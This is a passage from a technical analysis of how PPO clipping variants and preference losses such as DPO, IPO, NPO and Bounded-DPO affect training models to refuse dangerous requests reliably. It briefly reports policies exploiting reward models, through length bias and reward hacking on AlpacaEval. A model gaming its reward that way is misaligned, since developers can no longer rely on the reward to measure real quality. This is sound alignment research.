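The more serious drawback is that clipping holds back rare tokens most. A fixed upper limit lets a token's probability rise by at most ε times its old value in each round. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Li and colleagues show that a larger fixed ε is a poor remedy. For a token at 0.08 to gain 0.4 in one round, ε would have to be about 5. The same ε would let a token at 0.8 rise by 4 before clipping took effect, although it has only 0.2 left to gain.

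Measurements during training agree with the arithmetic. In *DAPO*, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Li and colleagues found that in the first 50 rounds, up to 60% of ordinary clipping kept tokens with probabilities below 0.2 from becoming more likely.

This matters when refusals start out rare, as they might in a model that developers have trained only to be helpful. Sampling is then a bigger obstacle than clipping. If a developer draws 16 responses to each prompt, as in *DAPO*, a refusal with a probability of 0.0001 will appear in about one group in 625. Until one appears, PPO has no refusal to reward. Developers usually tune the model on examples of good answers first, which eases both problems. If that tuning raises the refusal token's probability to 0.1, the clip range allows it to pass 0.5 in nine rounds.

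*DAPO* proposes Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. This is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy's responses to a prompt become nearly identical and leave training little variety to learn from. Adding Clip-Higher raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%. The full system raised it from 30% to 50%.

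The lower limit stays because relaxing it would drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero and shrink the range of responses the policy can sample. That would be a problem in maths, where an unlikely token may begin the only correct solution, but when someone asks for a nerve agent, training should drive some tokens towards zero. A lower limit of 0.8 only delays this, since 59 idealised rounds are enough to bring a token's probability close to zero.

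### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping increases entropy at the lower end of the clip range and decreases it at the upper end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a simplified policy and trace it to the way language models give one token nearly all the probability at most positions. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps.

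A token with probability 0.99 cannot rise by 20%, so only rare tokens reach the upper limit at such positions. Clipping stops them from gaining more, which leaves the distribution more concentrated than it would otherwise be. The lower limit stops training from pushing rare tokens down further, which preserves some variety.

Park and colleagues confirmed both effects in a real network. They copied a model partway through training and gave each copy the same next update, but with different clipping limits switched on. The upper limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other was active. The upper limit's effect was more than twice as large as the lower limit's.

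They also trained models with random rewards unrelated to answer quality. Without clipping, such rewards should leave entropy unchanged on average. With the usual symmetrical clipping range, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It stayed roughly constant in a network with random initial weights, whose predictions have no dominant token.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, likewise find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. They mainly examine a puzzling earlier finding that random rewards improved some models' maths scores. Shao and colleagues (2025) attributed this to clipping, which lets already likely answers gain more probability than unlikely ones. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping carries no useful information about which answers are right, and that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better performance.

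The drift is a reason to doubt that clipping weakens strong preferences for refusing or complying. If it also occurs at the token that determines whether the policy refuses or complies, the policy's usual choice will become more common, even if the reward favours neither. But the experiments measured average entropy over tokens, mostly in answers to maths problems, and that average could fall solely because the wording became less varied.

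Removing the upper limit made models better at finding a correct answer over repeated attempts. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and sampled 32 answers to each problem in four sets of maths problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 53.5% with ordinary clipping to 58.5% without the upper limit, while the average accuracy of single answers barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit instead reduced the share to 50.2% and the average accuracy to 35.6%, though results varied considerably between runs.

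In mathematics, it is useful to raise the chance that at least one of many answers is an unusual success, because a checker can pick out the correct one. For a dangerous request, the comparable figure is the chance that at least one of many answers is harmful. Changes to clipping that preserve unlikely answers could therefore improve a reasoning model and also make near-absolute refusal harder to reach. Added variety would do no harm if it were confined to refusals, but a developer cannot determine from entropy alone whether it is.

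### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Several newer methods replace the fixed limit on the ratio. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, although it moves less than 0.1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total, but the ratio of 0.81 is within the usual clipping range.

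Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), measures how much the distribution over next tokens changes. In its simplest version, training stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a fixed amount δ, which they set to 0.2 in most of their larger experiments.

Li and colleagues' method, BandPO, begins with a limit δ on the divergence between the old and new distributions. It then works out the highest and lowest ratios that this limit allows for each token. With one measure of divergence, Pearson's χ², the limits for a token with old probability p are

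1 ± √( δ(1 − p) / p )

with a lower limit of zero where the formula gives a negative number. The range is very wide for rare tokens and narrows to almost nothing as p approaches 1. An earlier method, DCPO, also widens the range for rare tokens. Li and colleagues object that its upper limit for likely tokens is higher than any probability could reach, so it doesn't restrict them.

The table applies each rule to the idealised case. The last column gives the lowest probability a near-absolute refusal could reach in one round before the rule stopped the downward push.

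| Rule | Rounds for a refusal token to go from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Rounds for compliance to go from 0.5 to one in a million | Lowest value after one round for a refusal token at 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 47 | 59 | 0.80 |
| Clip-Higher, 0.8 to 1.28 | 35 | 59 | 0.80 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| BandPO with χ², δ = 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 0.9997 |

The newer rules allow near-absolute refusal to develop within a few rounds. Once compliance is unlikely, they barely limit its further decline, because little probability is left to move.

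The last column shows that PPO can weaken a strong preference much faster than it builds one, a problem that the worry about capped preferences doesn't cover. Building a 13.8-nat preference from an even start takes 59 idealised rounds, but one round could reduce it to 1.4 nats without leaving the clip range. The simplest form of DPPO allows the same drop. Under BandPO, the preference would fall no lower than about 8 nats in one round.

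A drop that large is more likely to come from training on other prompts than from penalising the refusal itself. The direct penalty would have little effect, because the softmax makes the push on a token proportional to one minus its probability, and that difference is one in a million here. But if developers penalise refusals of harmless requests, the change can spread through the shared weights to refusals of dangerous ones. All these rules check only the tokens in the current batch, so they don't directly protect the refusal of a dangerous prompt that isn't in it.

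### What the replacements achieved

Most of the evidence for the new rules comes from training on maths problems. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with two alternatives in five large experiments, using Qwen models with 8 billion or 30 billion parameters. One was Clip-Higher, added to GRPO, a version of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The other, CISPO, keeps every token's gradient however far its probability has moved. DPPO learned faster, reached higher rewards and stayed stable, while both alternatives collapsed in at least one experiment.

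BandPO's gains were smaller but fairly consistent. Li and colleagues tested four models on three sets of competition problems and reported average accuracy over 32 answers per problem, using a version of the method based on KL divergence:

| Model | GRPO | With Clip-Higher | With BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
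| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

Loosening BandPO's limits on likely tokens to match Clip-Higher lowered average accuracy for all four models. Tight limits on confident predictions therefore seem to help in maths, and the same limits could protect a confident refusal from a bad update.

Qi and colleagues also looked for the updates that cause training to collapse. They took an unstable method with no limit on updates and blocked only those that lowered the probability of a token from a penalised answer by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise it. They suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model gives high probability can damage what the model has already learned.

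If the same holds for safety training, the risk of instability comes early, when the policy still complies often. Lowering compliance from 1% to one in a million adds 9.2 nats to the preference for refusal but shifts less than 0.01 of the probability. Once the policy refused reliably in the ordinary sense, training it to refuse almost absolutely would therefore add little instability.

Limits on each update don't guarantee stable training by themselves. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) repeated the test on 1,460 solvable problems. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, while DPPO remained stable. But DPPO also became unstable when they made the advantage calculation rely more on the critic's predictions. Keeping those predictions within the range of possible rewards made training stable again.

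Two of the papers go beyond reasoning tasks to cover training on general preferences. Çağatan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to compare clipping with their quadratic penalty. With clipping, the responses grew longer as the reward rose. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with clipping and 55.6 with the penalty. So clipping did not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

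The closest of these experiments to safety training was one in which Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPPO again earned a higher reward than GRPO, but that reward was a reward model's score. None of the papers on clipping discussed here reports a refusal rate among its main results.

Another of their experiments shows a risk that comes with faster learning. They trained the same Qwen model on a general set of preferences and tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares its answers with those of another model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a reward of 51 and won 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450 its reward had reached 70, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. A reward model that wrongly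 favours some harmful answers would pose the same danger, and a looser limit on each update would let the policy learn that mistake sooner.

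## Preference losses with a finite target

A finite target margin limits the final preference itself, unlike PPO's clip range. Once the gap between the chosen and rejected responses reaches the target, the loss either stops widening it or narrows it again if it grows further. The best-known example is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to fix a flaw in DPO.

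### When every label agrees

DPO's fault is that its best policy gives zero probability to a response that always loses, whatever the value of β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A single comparison is always unanimous, so unanimous labels are the normal case in practice.

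A network that could adjust each pair separately would therefore push the probability of every rejected response towards zero. Real training runs end before this happens. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that the gap has no finite equilibrium under standard DPO, and attributes the plateaus seen in practice to the loss's shrinking gradient, noise, falling learning rates and the end of training.

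RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Developers can still stop training early, but then the strength of the preference depends on how long they train.

### From win rates to a finite target

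Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective:

maximise E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of comparison responses μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the reward is very large when the preference for y over y′ is nearly unanimous.

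IPO leaves the probability as it is, so Ψ is the identity function. The reward for a response is then its average win rate against responses from μ, written w(y), which lies between 0 and 1. The solution has the same form as before:

log[ π*(a) / π*(b) ] = log[ πref(a) / πref(b) ] + ( w(a) − w(b) ) / β

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so no pair can shift by more than 1/β.

The win rates are unknown, so training has to use individual labels. Let h be the shift in the log-odds of one response against another since training began. For each pair drawn from μ, IPO penalizes the squared difference between h and a target, which is 1/β if the first response won and 0 if it lost. One label is a crude estimate of the difference between two average win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that the errors cancel over the whole distribution of pairs.

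Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the target is 1/β. With the rejected response first, h changes sign and the target is 0. The sum of the two terms is

(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2 · ( h − 1/(2β) )² + a constant

Dropping the constant and the factor of 2 leaves the loss that training uses, averaged over the pairs:

L_IPO = ( log[ π(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

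IPO therefore pushes every pair's gap towards a shift of 1/(2β), raising the gap if the shift is too small and lowering it if the shift is too large. Azar and colleagues prove that only one policy minimises the loss, provided μ covers every response the reference policy can give. If raters compare only two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because it doesn't determine the probability of the third. Nor does it determine the probability of a harmful response whose wording resembles nothing in the data.

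When raters disagree about a pair, IPO averages their targets. If a beats b with probability p and no other responses are involved, the best shift is (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, raising p from 0.99 to 1 moves IPO's optimum from 4.9 to 5 nats and DPO's from 46 nats to infinity. Near p = 0.99, an error in p changes DPO's optimum about 100 times as much as IPO's, because DPO's conversion from probability to score is much steeper there.

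### The small-scale experiments

Azar and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a few fixed responses without a prompt. When two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO's best policy chooses the winner with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO's best policy chooses it 100% of the time.

They then trained policies on samples. One dataset had three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to a for every β they tried, while IPO's policy stayed close to its even starting point when β was large. The results hardly varied over ten random seeds.

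Another experiment included a response, c, that never won a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common case in real data, since most responses appear rarely and may never win. But the dataset they print contains only two contradictory comparisons between a and b. Neither loss could change c's probability with that data, so the actual run presumably included a comparison that c lost.

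In the last test, preferences among four responses were partly circular. At β = 0.1, IPO picked the response with the best average win rate, 69%, while DPO picked one that averaged 50% but beat one other response 99% of the time. The DPO loss alone can't explain that choice, because its exact optimum also ranks responses by average win rate if every pair is compared equally often. Sampling or incomplete training probably played a part.

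These experiments support the algebra for the simplest cases. They involve no language model, and Azar and colleagues leave that test to later work.

### What the target allows for refusals

Suppose raters prefer every refusal of a dangerous request to every harmful answer and have no preference within either group, with ties counted as half a win. If m is the share of refusals in μ, a refusal has a win rate of m/2 + (1 − m), and a harmful answer has a win rate of (1 − m)/2. The difference is one half for any m. The log-probability of each refusal therefore rises by 1/(2β) nats relative to each harmful answer, and the log-odds of refusing rise by the same amount.

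At β = 0.1 the rise is 5 nats. What that achieves depends on the reference policy:

| Compliance in the reference policy | Compliance after training at β = 0.1 | β that reaches one in a million | Rounds to one in a million at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.031 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.036 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.054 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each round uses the previous round's final policy as its reference, so the 5-nat allowance resets. Developers can reuse the same pairs in each round, because the shift doesn't depend on how often harmful answers occur in μ.

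Premise 3 is therefore true of IPO in a limited sense. For a given β and reference policy, IPO caps the shift from that policy, and at β = 0.1 the cap rules out near-absolute refusal from all three starting points. But the developer chooses both β and the reference policy.

The assumption about ties strongly affects the result. Suppose 90% of the responses in μ comply, and raters also rank the harmful answers by quality. The best harmful answer beats all the other harmful answers, so its win rate is close to 0.9, against 0.95 for a refusal. At β = 0.1, training raises the refusal's log-odds against that answer by only 0.5 nats. If the harmful answers' win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, training lowers compliance from 90% to 38%, rather than to the 5.7% expected with ties. DPO's optimum avoids this problem because a refusal that always wins has an infinite advantage over even the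 best harmful answer. With IPO, a developer would do better to leave out comparisons between two harmful answers.

### Label smoothing and hinge losses

Label smoothing gives DPO a finite target as well. It treats every label as having a small probability ε of being wrong, which changes the loss to

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βh) − ε · log σ(−βh)

This is smallest where σ(βh) = 1 − ε, that is, at a shift of

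h = ln( (1 − ε)/ε ) / β

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the target is 46 nats, the same as if 1% of real labels were reversed. A policy that started at 90% compliance and reached this target would comply about once in 10¹⁹ attempts. Even with ε = 0.16, the target exceeds the 16 nats needed to go from 90% compliance to near-absolute refusal. With ε = 0.01, the push toward refusal still has about a third of its initial strength after a shift of 16 nats. Label smoothing therefore makes the target depend on β again when labels are unanimous, while still allowing strong refusals.

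A hinge loss has the form max(0, m − h), where h is the preference gap and m is the target margin. Its gradient with respect to h has constant size until the gap reaches m and is zero after that. The target is therefore a minimum: the loss doesn't shrink a gap that has grown past m for some other reason, whereas IPO moves it back toward the target.

| Loss | Shift at which it is smallest | Effect beyond that shift | Compliance at the minimum, from 90% |
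|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 5 nats | Pulls back, harder with distance | 5.7% |
| Smoothed DPO, ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 | 46 nats | Pulls back weakly | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| Hinge, m = 16 nats | 16 nats or more | None | 1 in a million or less |
| DPO with unanimous labels | No finite value | Keeps pushing, ever more weakly | Approaches zero |

The table measures every gap relative to the reference policy, but some methods use the raw difference in log-probability between the two responses. SLiC-HF, an early preference method with a hinge loss, does this and uses a separate term to keep the policy close to the reference. Raw differences depend heavily on length. For example, a 300-token harmful answer averaging −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −150, while a 20-token refusal averaging −3 has a log-probability of −60, so the refusal is 90 nats ahead before training begins. The policy may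 still comply nearly every time, because there are so many possible long answers. A hinge loss with a target of 16 nats would be zero on this pair, so it would not train the policy to refuse.

Measuring from the reference policy also has a weakness, because a policy can reach a low loss while still favouring the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that, as β grows, DPO's loss approaches a hinge on the raw difference, with the reference policy's difference as its target. That target is negative if the reference policy favours the rejected response. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy favours a harmful answer over a refusal by 60 nats. Once training has cut this to 10 nats, the loss is 1% of its initial value, though the harmful answer is still far more probable than the refusal. The paper proposes a loss whose target can't fall below zero.

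### Whether a finite target gives better policies

A loss with a finite target has a practical advantage unrelated to refusals. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) examines how far a learned policy can be from the ideal one when its loss is almost at the minimum. The answer depends on the curvature of the loss. A small excess loss means a small error in the gap if the loss curves strongly, but if the loss is nearly flat, the gap can be badly wrong with almost no increase in loss. The squared loss in IPO has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls exponentially as the gap grows.

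Agarwal and colleagues' bound assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy and that the data cover that policy's responses. It also compares each policy with the ideal for the loss it was trained on. For refusals, IPO's ideal is the capped policy, so getting close to it does not guarantee near-absolute refusal. They consider the preference model behind the squared loss less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

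Both losses were tested on summarising online posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged the summaries against those of the initial policy. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. By the end, the average gap was about 73 nats with the logistic loss and between 4.7 and 4.9 with the squared loss.

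Part of that difference comes from the settings, since the best β was 0.1 for the logistic loss and the squared-loss results used 0.5. The version of the squared loss used there also has a target of 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so the target at β = 0.5 is 2 nats. The average gap apparently ended at more than twice that, so a finite target isn't a strict limit in a real network. People's taste in summaries can't reasonably justify a preference of 73 nats. Refusing a nerve-agent request might justify one, but in this experiment the large gaps came with a collapse in the quality of everything the model wrote.

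IPO looks less impressive when developers stop training at a sensible point. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for four training set-ups. DPO beat IPO in three of them, 40.2% to 35.9% and 51.9% to 40.6% with versions of Llama 3, and 70.4% to 62.6% with Gemma 2. IPO was ahead only with Mistral, 22.3% to 20.3%. Together with the summarisation results, this suggests that a finite target mainly protects against training for too long.

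Fan and colleagues also directly tested the effect of pulling large gaps back to the target. Their own loss squares the distance between a gap and its target, much as IPO does, but has almost no effect once the gap exceeds the target. A Llama 3 model trained with this loss won 57.5% of comparisons. With a strict hinge, which has no effect past the target, it won 57.2%. When they let the squared loss pull large gaps back, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the model's 24.0% before training. The pull-back lowered the probability of good responses and raised that of bad ones.

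The damage can be smaller with other losses of this kind. IPO also pulls preferences back when they exceed its target, and it reached 40.6% with the same model. But these results give no reason to prefer pulling back over simply stopping at the target, and for refusals it is clearly better to set only a minimum preference strength.

### One target for every pair

IPO's target can be set high enough for near-absolute refusal, but the same β applies to every pair in the dataset. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.031 raises the target for refusals from 5 nats to 16. For a response that 60% of raters prefer, it raises the target from 1 nat to 3.2, which turns a slight preference into odds of about 25 to 1.

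Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this difficulty for a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under fairly mild assumptions, any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy on the poor prompts only by making it less than ideal on the good ones. This happens because these losses apply the same regularisation to every prompt, and with almost any set of labels, some movement away from the reference policy lowers the loss. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm, and a small amount might be acceptable in exchange for reliable refusals.

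Giving each pair its own margin is an obvious response. Khorasani and colleagues use datasets in which annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner. Their loss subtracts a margin proportional to the recorded strength k:

−log σ( ( βh − τk ) / q(x) )

The constant τ sets the size of the margins. The scale q(x) varies with the prompt, between 0.5 and 2, and controls how sharply the loss responds around the margin. A small network trained on the errors of five auxiliary models predicts q(x).

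These margins are soft because the loss continues to fall after βh passes τk. A margin inside a logistic loss raises the value of βh at which the gradient fades, but it doesn't cap βh. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.6 corresponds to a shift of 16 nats, and a developer could reserve such margins for dangerous requests.

The gains from margins alone were modest. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and had a reward model compare their answers with those of DPO-trained models on 800 prompts. With only the margins added to DPO, the smaller model won 50.6% of comparisons and the larger one won 54.8%. With the full method, which also divides each response's log-ratio by its length, they won 61.5% and 65.3%. Without the learned scale, the larger model won 56.6%. These tests measure general answer quality, so they show that unequal margins are workable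 but not how they affect refusals.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) scale the margin by how much two responses differ in meaning. They argue that a large uniform margin makes a model learn spurious differences between responses that mean nearly the same thing. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, their method ranked 70.0% of the most ambiguous pairs correctly, compared with 59.0% for DPO. This rule would usually set a wide margin between a refusal and a set of instructions. But two answers that differ in a single quantity can mean almost the same thing even when one is much more dangerous, and the rule would set a narrow margin between them.

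Fan and colleagues measure the margin in a different unit. They divide the difference between two responses' average log-probabilities per token by the absolute value of their sum, which always gives a number between −1 and 1. This bounds the margin but leaves the strength of the preference unbounded. Two 100-token responses with average log-probabilities of −1 and −2.08 have a ratio of 0.35 and are 108 nats apart, while two others with probabilities of 82% and 13.5% have a higher ratio, 0.82, but are only 1.8 nats apart. A bounded target in these units is therefore weak evidence about whether near-absolute refusal is possible.

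Mohri and Zhong generally advise setting the margin "as large as optimization stability permits". They derive this advice from a bound on how often a model ranks pairs in the wrong order. A larger margin tightens the bound as long as the model can reach that margin, and a language model's scores have no built-in limit. The bound concerns only the order of the responses, so it gives no reason to avoid a large margin or to aim for a moderate preference where raters are divided. The advice fits well for refusals of the most dangerous requests, where both the order and the strength of the preference matter.

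How easily a model reaches a margin depends on how the loss treats pairs that fall short. Mohri and Zhong trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a fixed margin of 1. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's loss, 94.5% with IPO's and 99.7% with a hinge raised to the third power, which pushes much harder on pairs far below the margin. The data contain contradictory judgements, so near-perfect accuracy probably means that the model fitted the training labels, including the errors. Mohri and Zhong also analyse losses that level off when a pair is badly misordered, and find that these give weaker guarantees. If a model starts out complying, such a loss would have little effect on the pairs that most need correcting.

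On held-out pairs, the models often missed the intended margin. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so limits how far the scores can spread. DPO reached the margin on 58.0% of test pairs, and their own method reached it on 72.3%. If refusals behaved the same way, more than a quarter of dangerous prompts would fall short of the developer's target, and raising the target would not by itself help with those prompts.

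## Preference losses whose pull fades

Unlike IPO, DPO sets no finite target for the preference gap when every label agrees. The gap keeps growing, slowed only by the shrinking gradient, and a loss that behaves this way is called saturating.

### The weight in DPO's gradient

As before, h is the shift in log-odds towards the chosen response since training began, so the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βh). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the chain rule gives

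∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βh) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

The part in brackets sets the direction of the update, while the weight σ(−βh) sets its strength. The weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the policy moves the wrong way, and falls towards 0 as the preference grows, but never reaches 0. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make a language model degenerate.

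*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same behaviour from win rates. In its analysis, DPO raises a response's probability as long as the response wins more often in the data than the current policy implies. A response that always wins has a true win rate of 1, but the implied rate is below 1 at any finite gap, so DPO keeps raising the response's probability.

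With β = 0.1, DPO's push still has 76% of its initial strength at a shift of 5 nats, where IPO's has reached zero.

### How long a strong preference takes

Suppose each training step changes h in proportion to the weight. Writing u for βh, the rate of change of u is proportional to 1/(1 + e^u), and the solution is

u + e^u = 1 + c·t

where t is the number of steps and c depends on the learning rate, the network and β. Once u is above 2 or 3, the exponential dominates and u is roughly log(c·t). Each further unit of u then takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total.

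A unit of u is 1/β nats of log-odds, so at β = 0.1 those extra steps buy ten nats:

| Shift in log-odds at β = 0.1 | Push remaining, relative to the start | Steps needed, relative to 13.8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 nats | 40% | 1 |
| 23 nats | 18% | 2.6 |
| 46 nats | 2% | 24 |
| 69 nats | 0.2% | 230 |

Reaching 13.8 nats takes only 1.6 times as long as it would if the push kept its initial strength. The fading matters much more with a larger β. The same shift takes about 70 times as long as with a constant push at β = 0.5, and 36,000 times as long at β = 1. Using β = 1 would therefore cap the shift in practice, even though the loss has no explicit cap.

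This calculation covers one pair at a constant learning rate. Similar pairs speed up the growth, and the falling learning rates of real runs slow it down. In the summarisation experiment with a logistic loss, the average gap was 73 nats, so a fading pull alone doesn't keep preferences moderate.

Premise 3 therefore doesn't hold for DPO's loss, at least at the usual values of β. But h measures only how much the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Training can widen that gap just by making the rejected response less likely, and several methods restrain this downward push.

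### Negative preference optimisation

The downward push is easiest to study in machine unlearning, which trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain text. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text. This loss has no minimum, and the softmax keeps its push on a token at nearly full strength even when the token is already unlikely.

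Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, propose a loss (NPO) that amounts to DPO with the chosen response left out:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log[ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ] )

NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(−βd), where d is how far the response's log-probability has fallen, in nats. This weight starts at 1 and fades at the same rate as DPO's. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

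Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic classifier whose training examples barely overlap, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They then tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

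Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the forgotten authors gave a p-value above 0.05. When 1% of the data had to be forgotten, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5% and 10%, it never succeeded, and the model's general abilities collapsed. NPO's scores levelled off and stayed stable. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data succeeded while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Giving the ordinary training more weight made this combination work even at 90%.

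The drawback is that NPO leaves unwanted text more likely than the same number of steps of gradient ascent would. Under the same assumption as before, and with β = 0.1, NPO has lowered a response's log-probability by about 10 nats when gradient ascent has lowered it by 13.8, so the response is still some 40 times as likely as under gradient ascent. When gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 nats, NPO has lowered it by 53. Most of the reduction that NPO gives up is therefore far beyond what near-absolute refusal requires.

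TOFU can't confirm this for dangerous requests, because its aim is to imitate a model that lacks the information, and such a model still guesses. NPO's successful models gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, whereas a developer would want the model to refuse a dangerous request. Models trained instead to reply "I don't know" also gave that reply to commonsense questions.

### Bounded-DPO

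Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that DPO's loss can approach its minimum through the rejected response alone. If π(y_l|x) goes to zero, so does the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · πref(y_l|x)

L_BDPO = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_mix(y_l|x) ] − β · log[ πref(y_w|x) / πref(y_l|x) ] )

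The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. With λ = 0.5, the recommended value, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap inside the loss. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when that probability is 1.

The mixture also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. The expression inside σ starts at zero and can't become negative if the loss on that pair never rises. In that case, π(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x) is at least π_mix(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x), which is at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half of its original probability.

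In exchange, the direct push against the rejected response almost disappears. Its strength contains the factor

λ · π(y_l|x) / π_mix(y_l|x)

which, with λ = 0.5, falls from one half to about one in 100 when the rejected response becomes 100 times less likely. After a fall of 13.8 nats it is one in a million, while DPO at β = 0.1 would still push with 40% of its initial strength. Bounded-DPO can still produce near-absolute refusal, but only by making refusals so likely that they leave almost no probability for anything else. A harmful answer may stay much more likely than under DPO if training raises one refusal wording mainly at the expense of other refusals.

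Cho and colleagues compared the methods on following precise instructions and on school mathematics:

| Test and model | DPO | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters | 25.3% | 27.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen with 7 billion | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen with 0.5 billion | 27.5% | 30.0% |

Each configuration was run once, so the smaller differences could be noise. In a separate experiment with 100 passes over a small dataset, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did. None of the experiments tested safety.

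### KTO's saturating value

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label for whether a single response is desirable, whereas the losses in DPO and Bounded-DPO need pairs of responses. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it.

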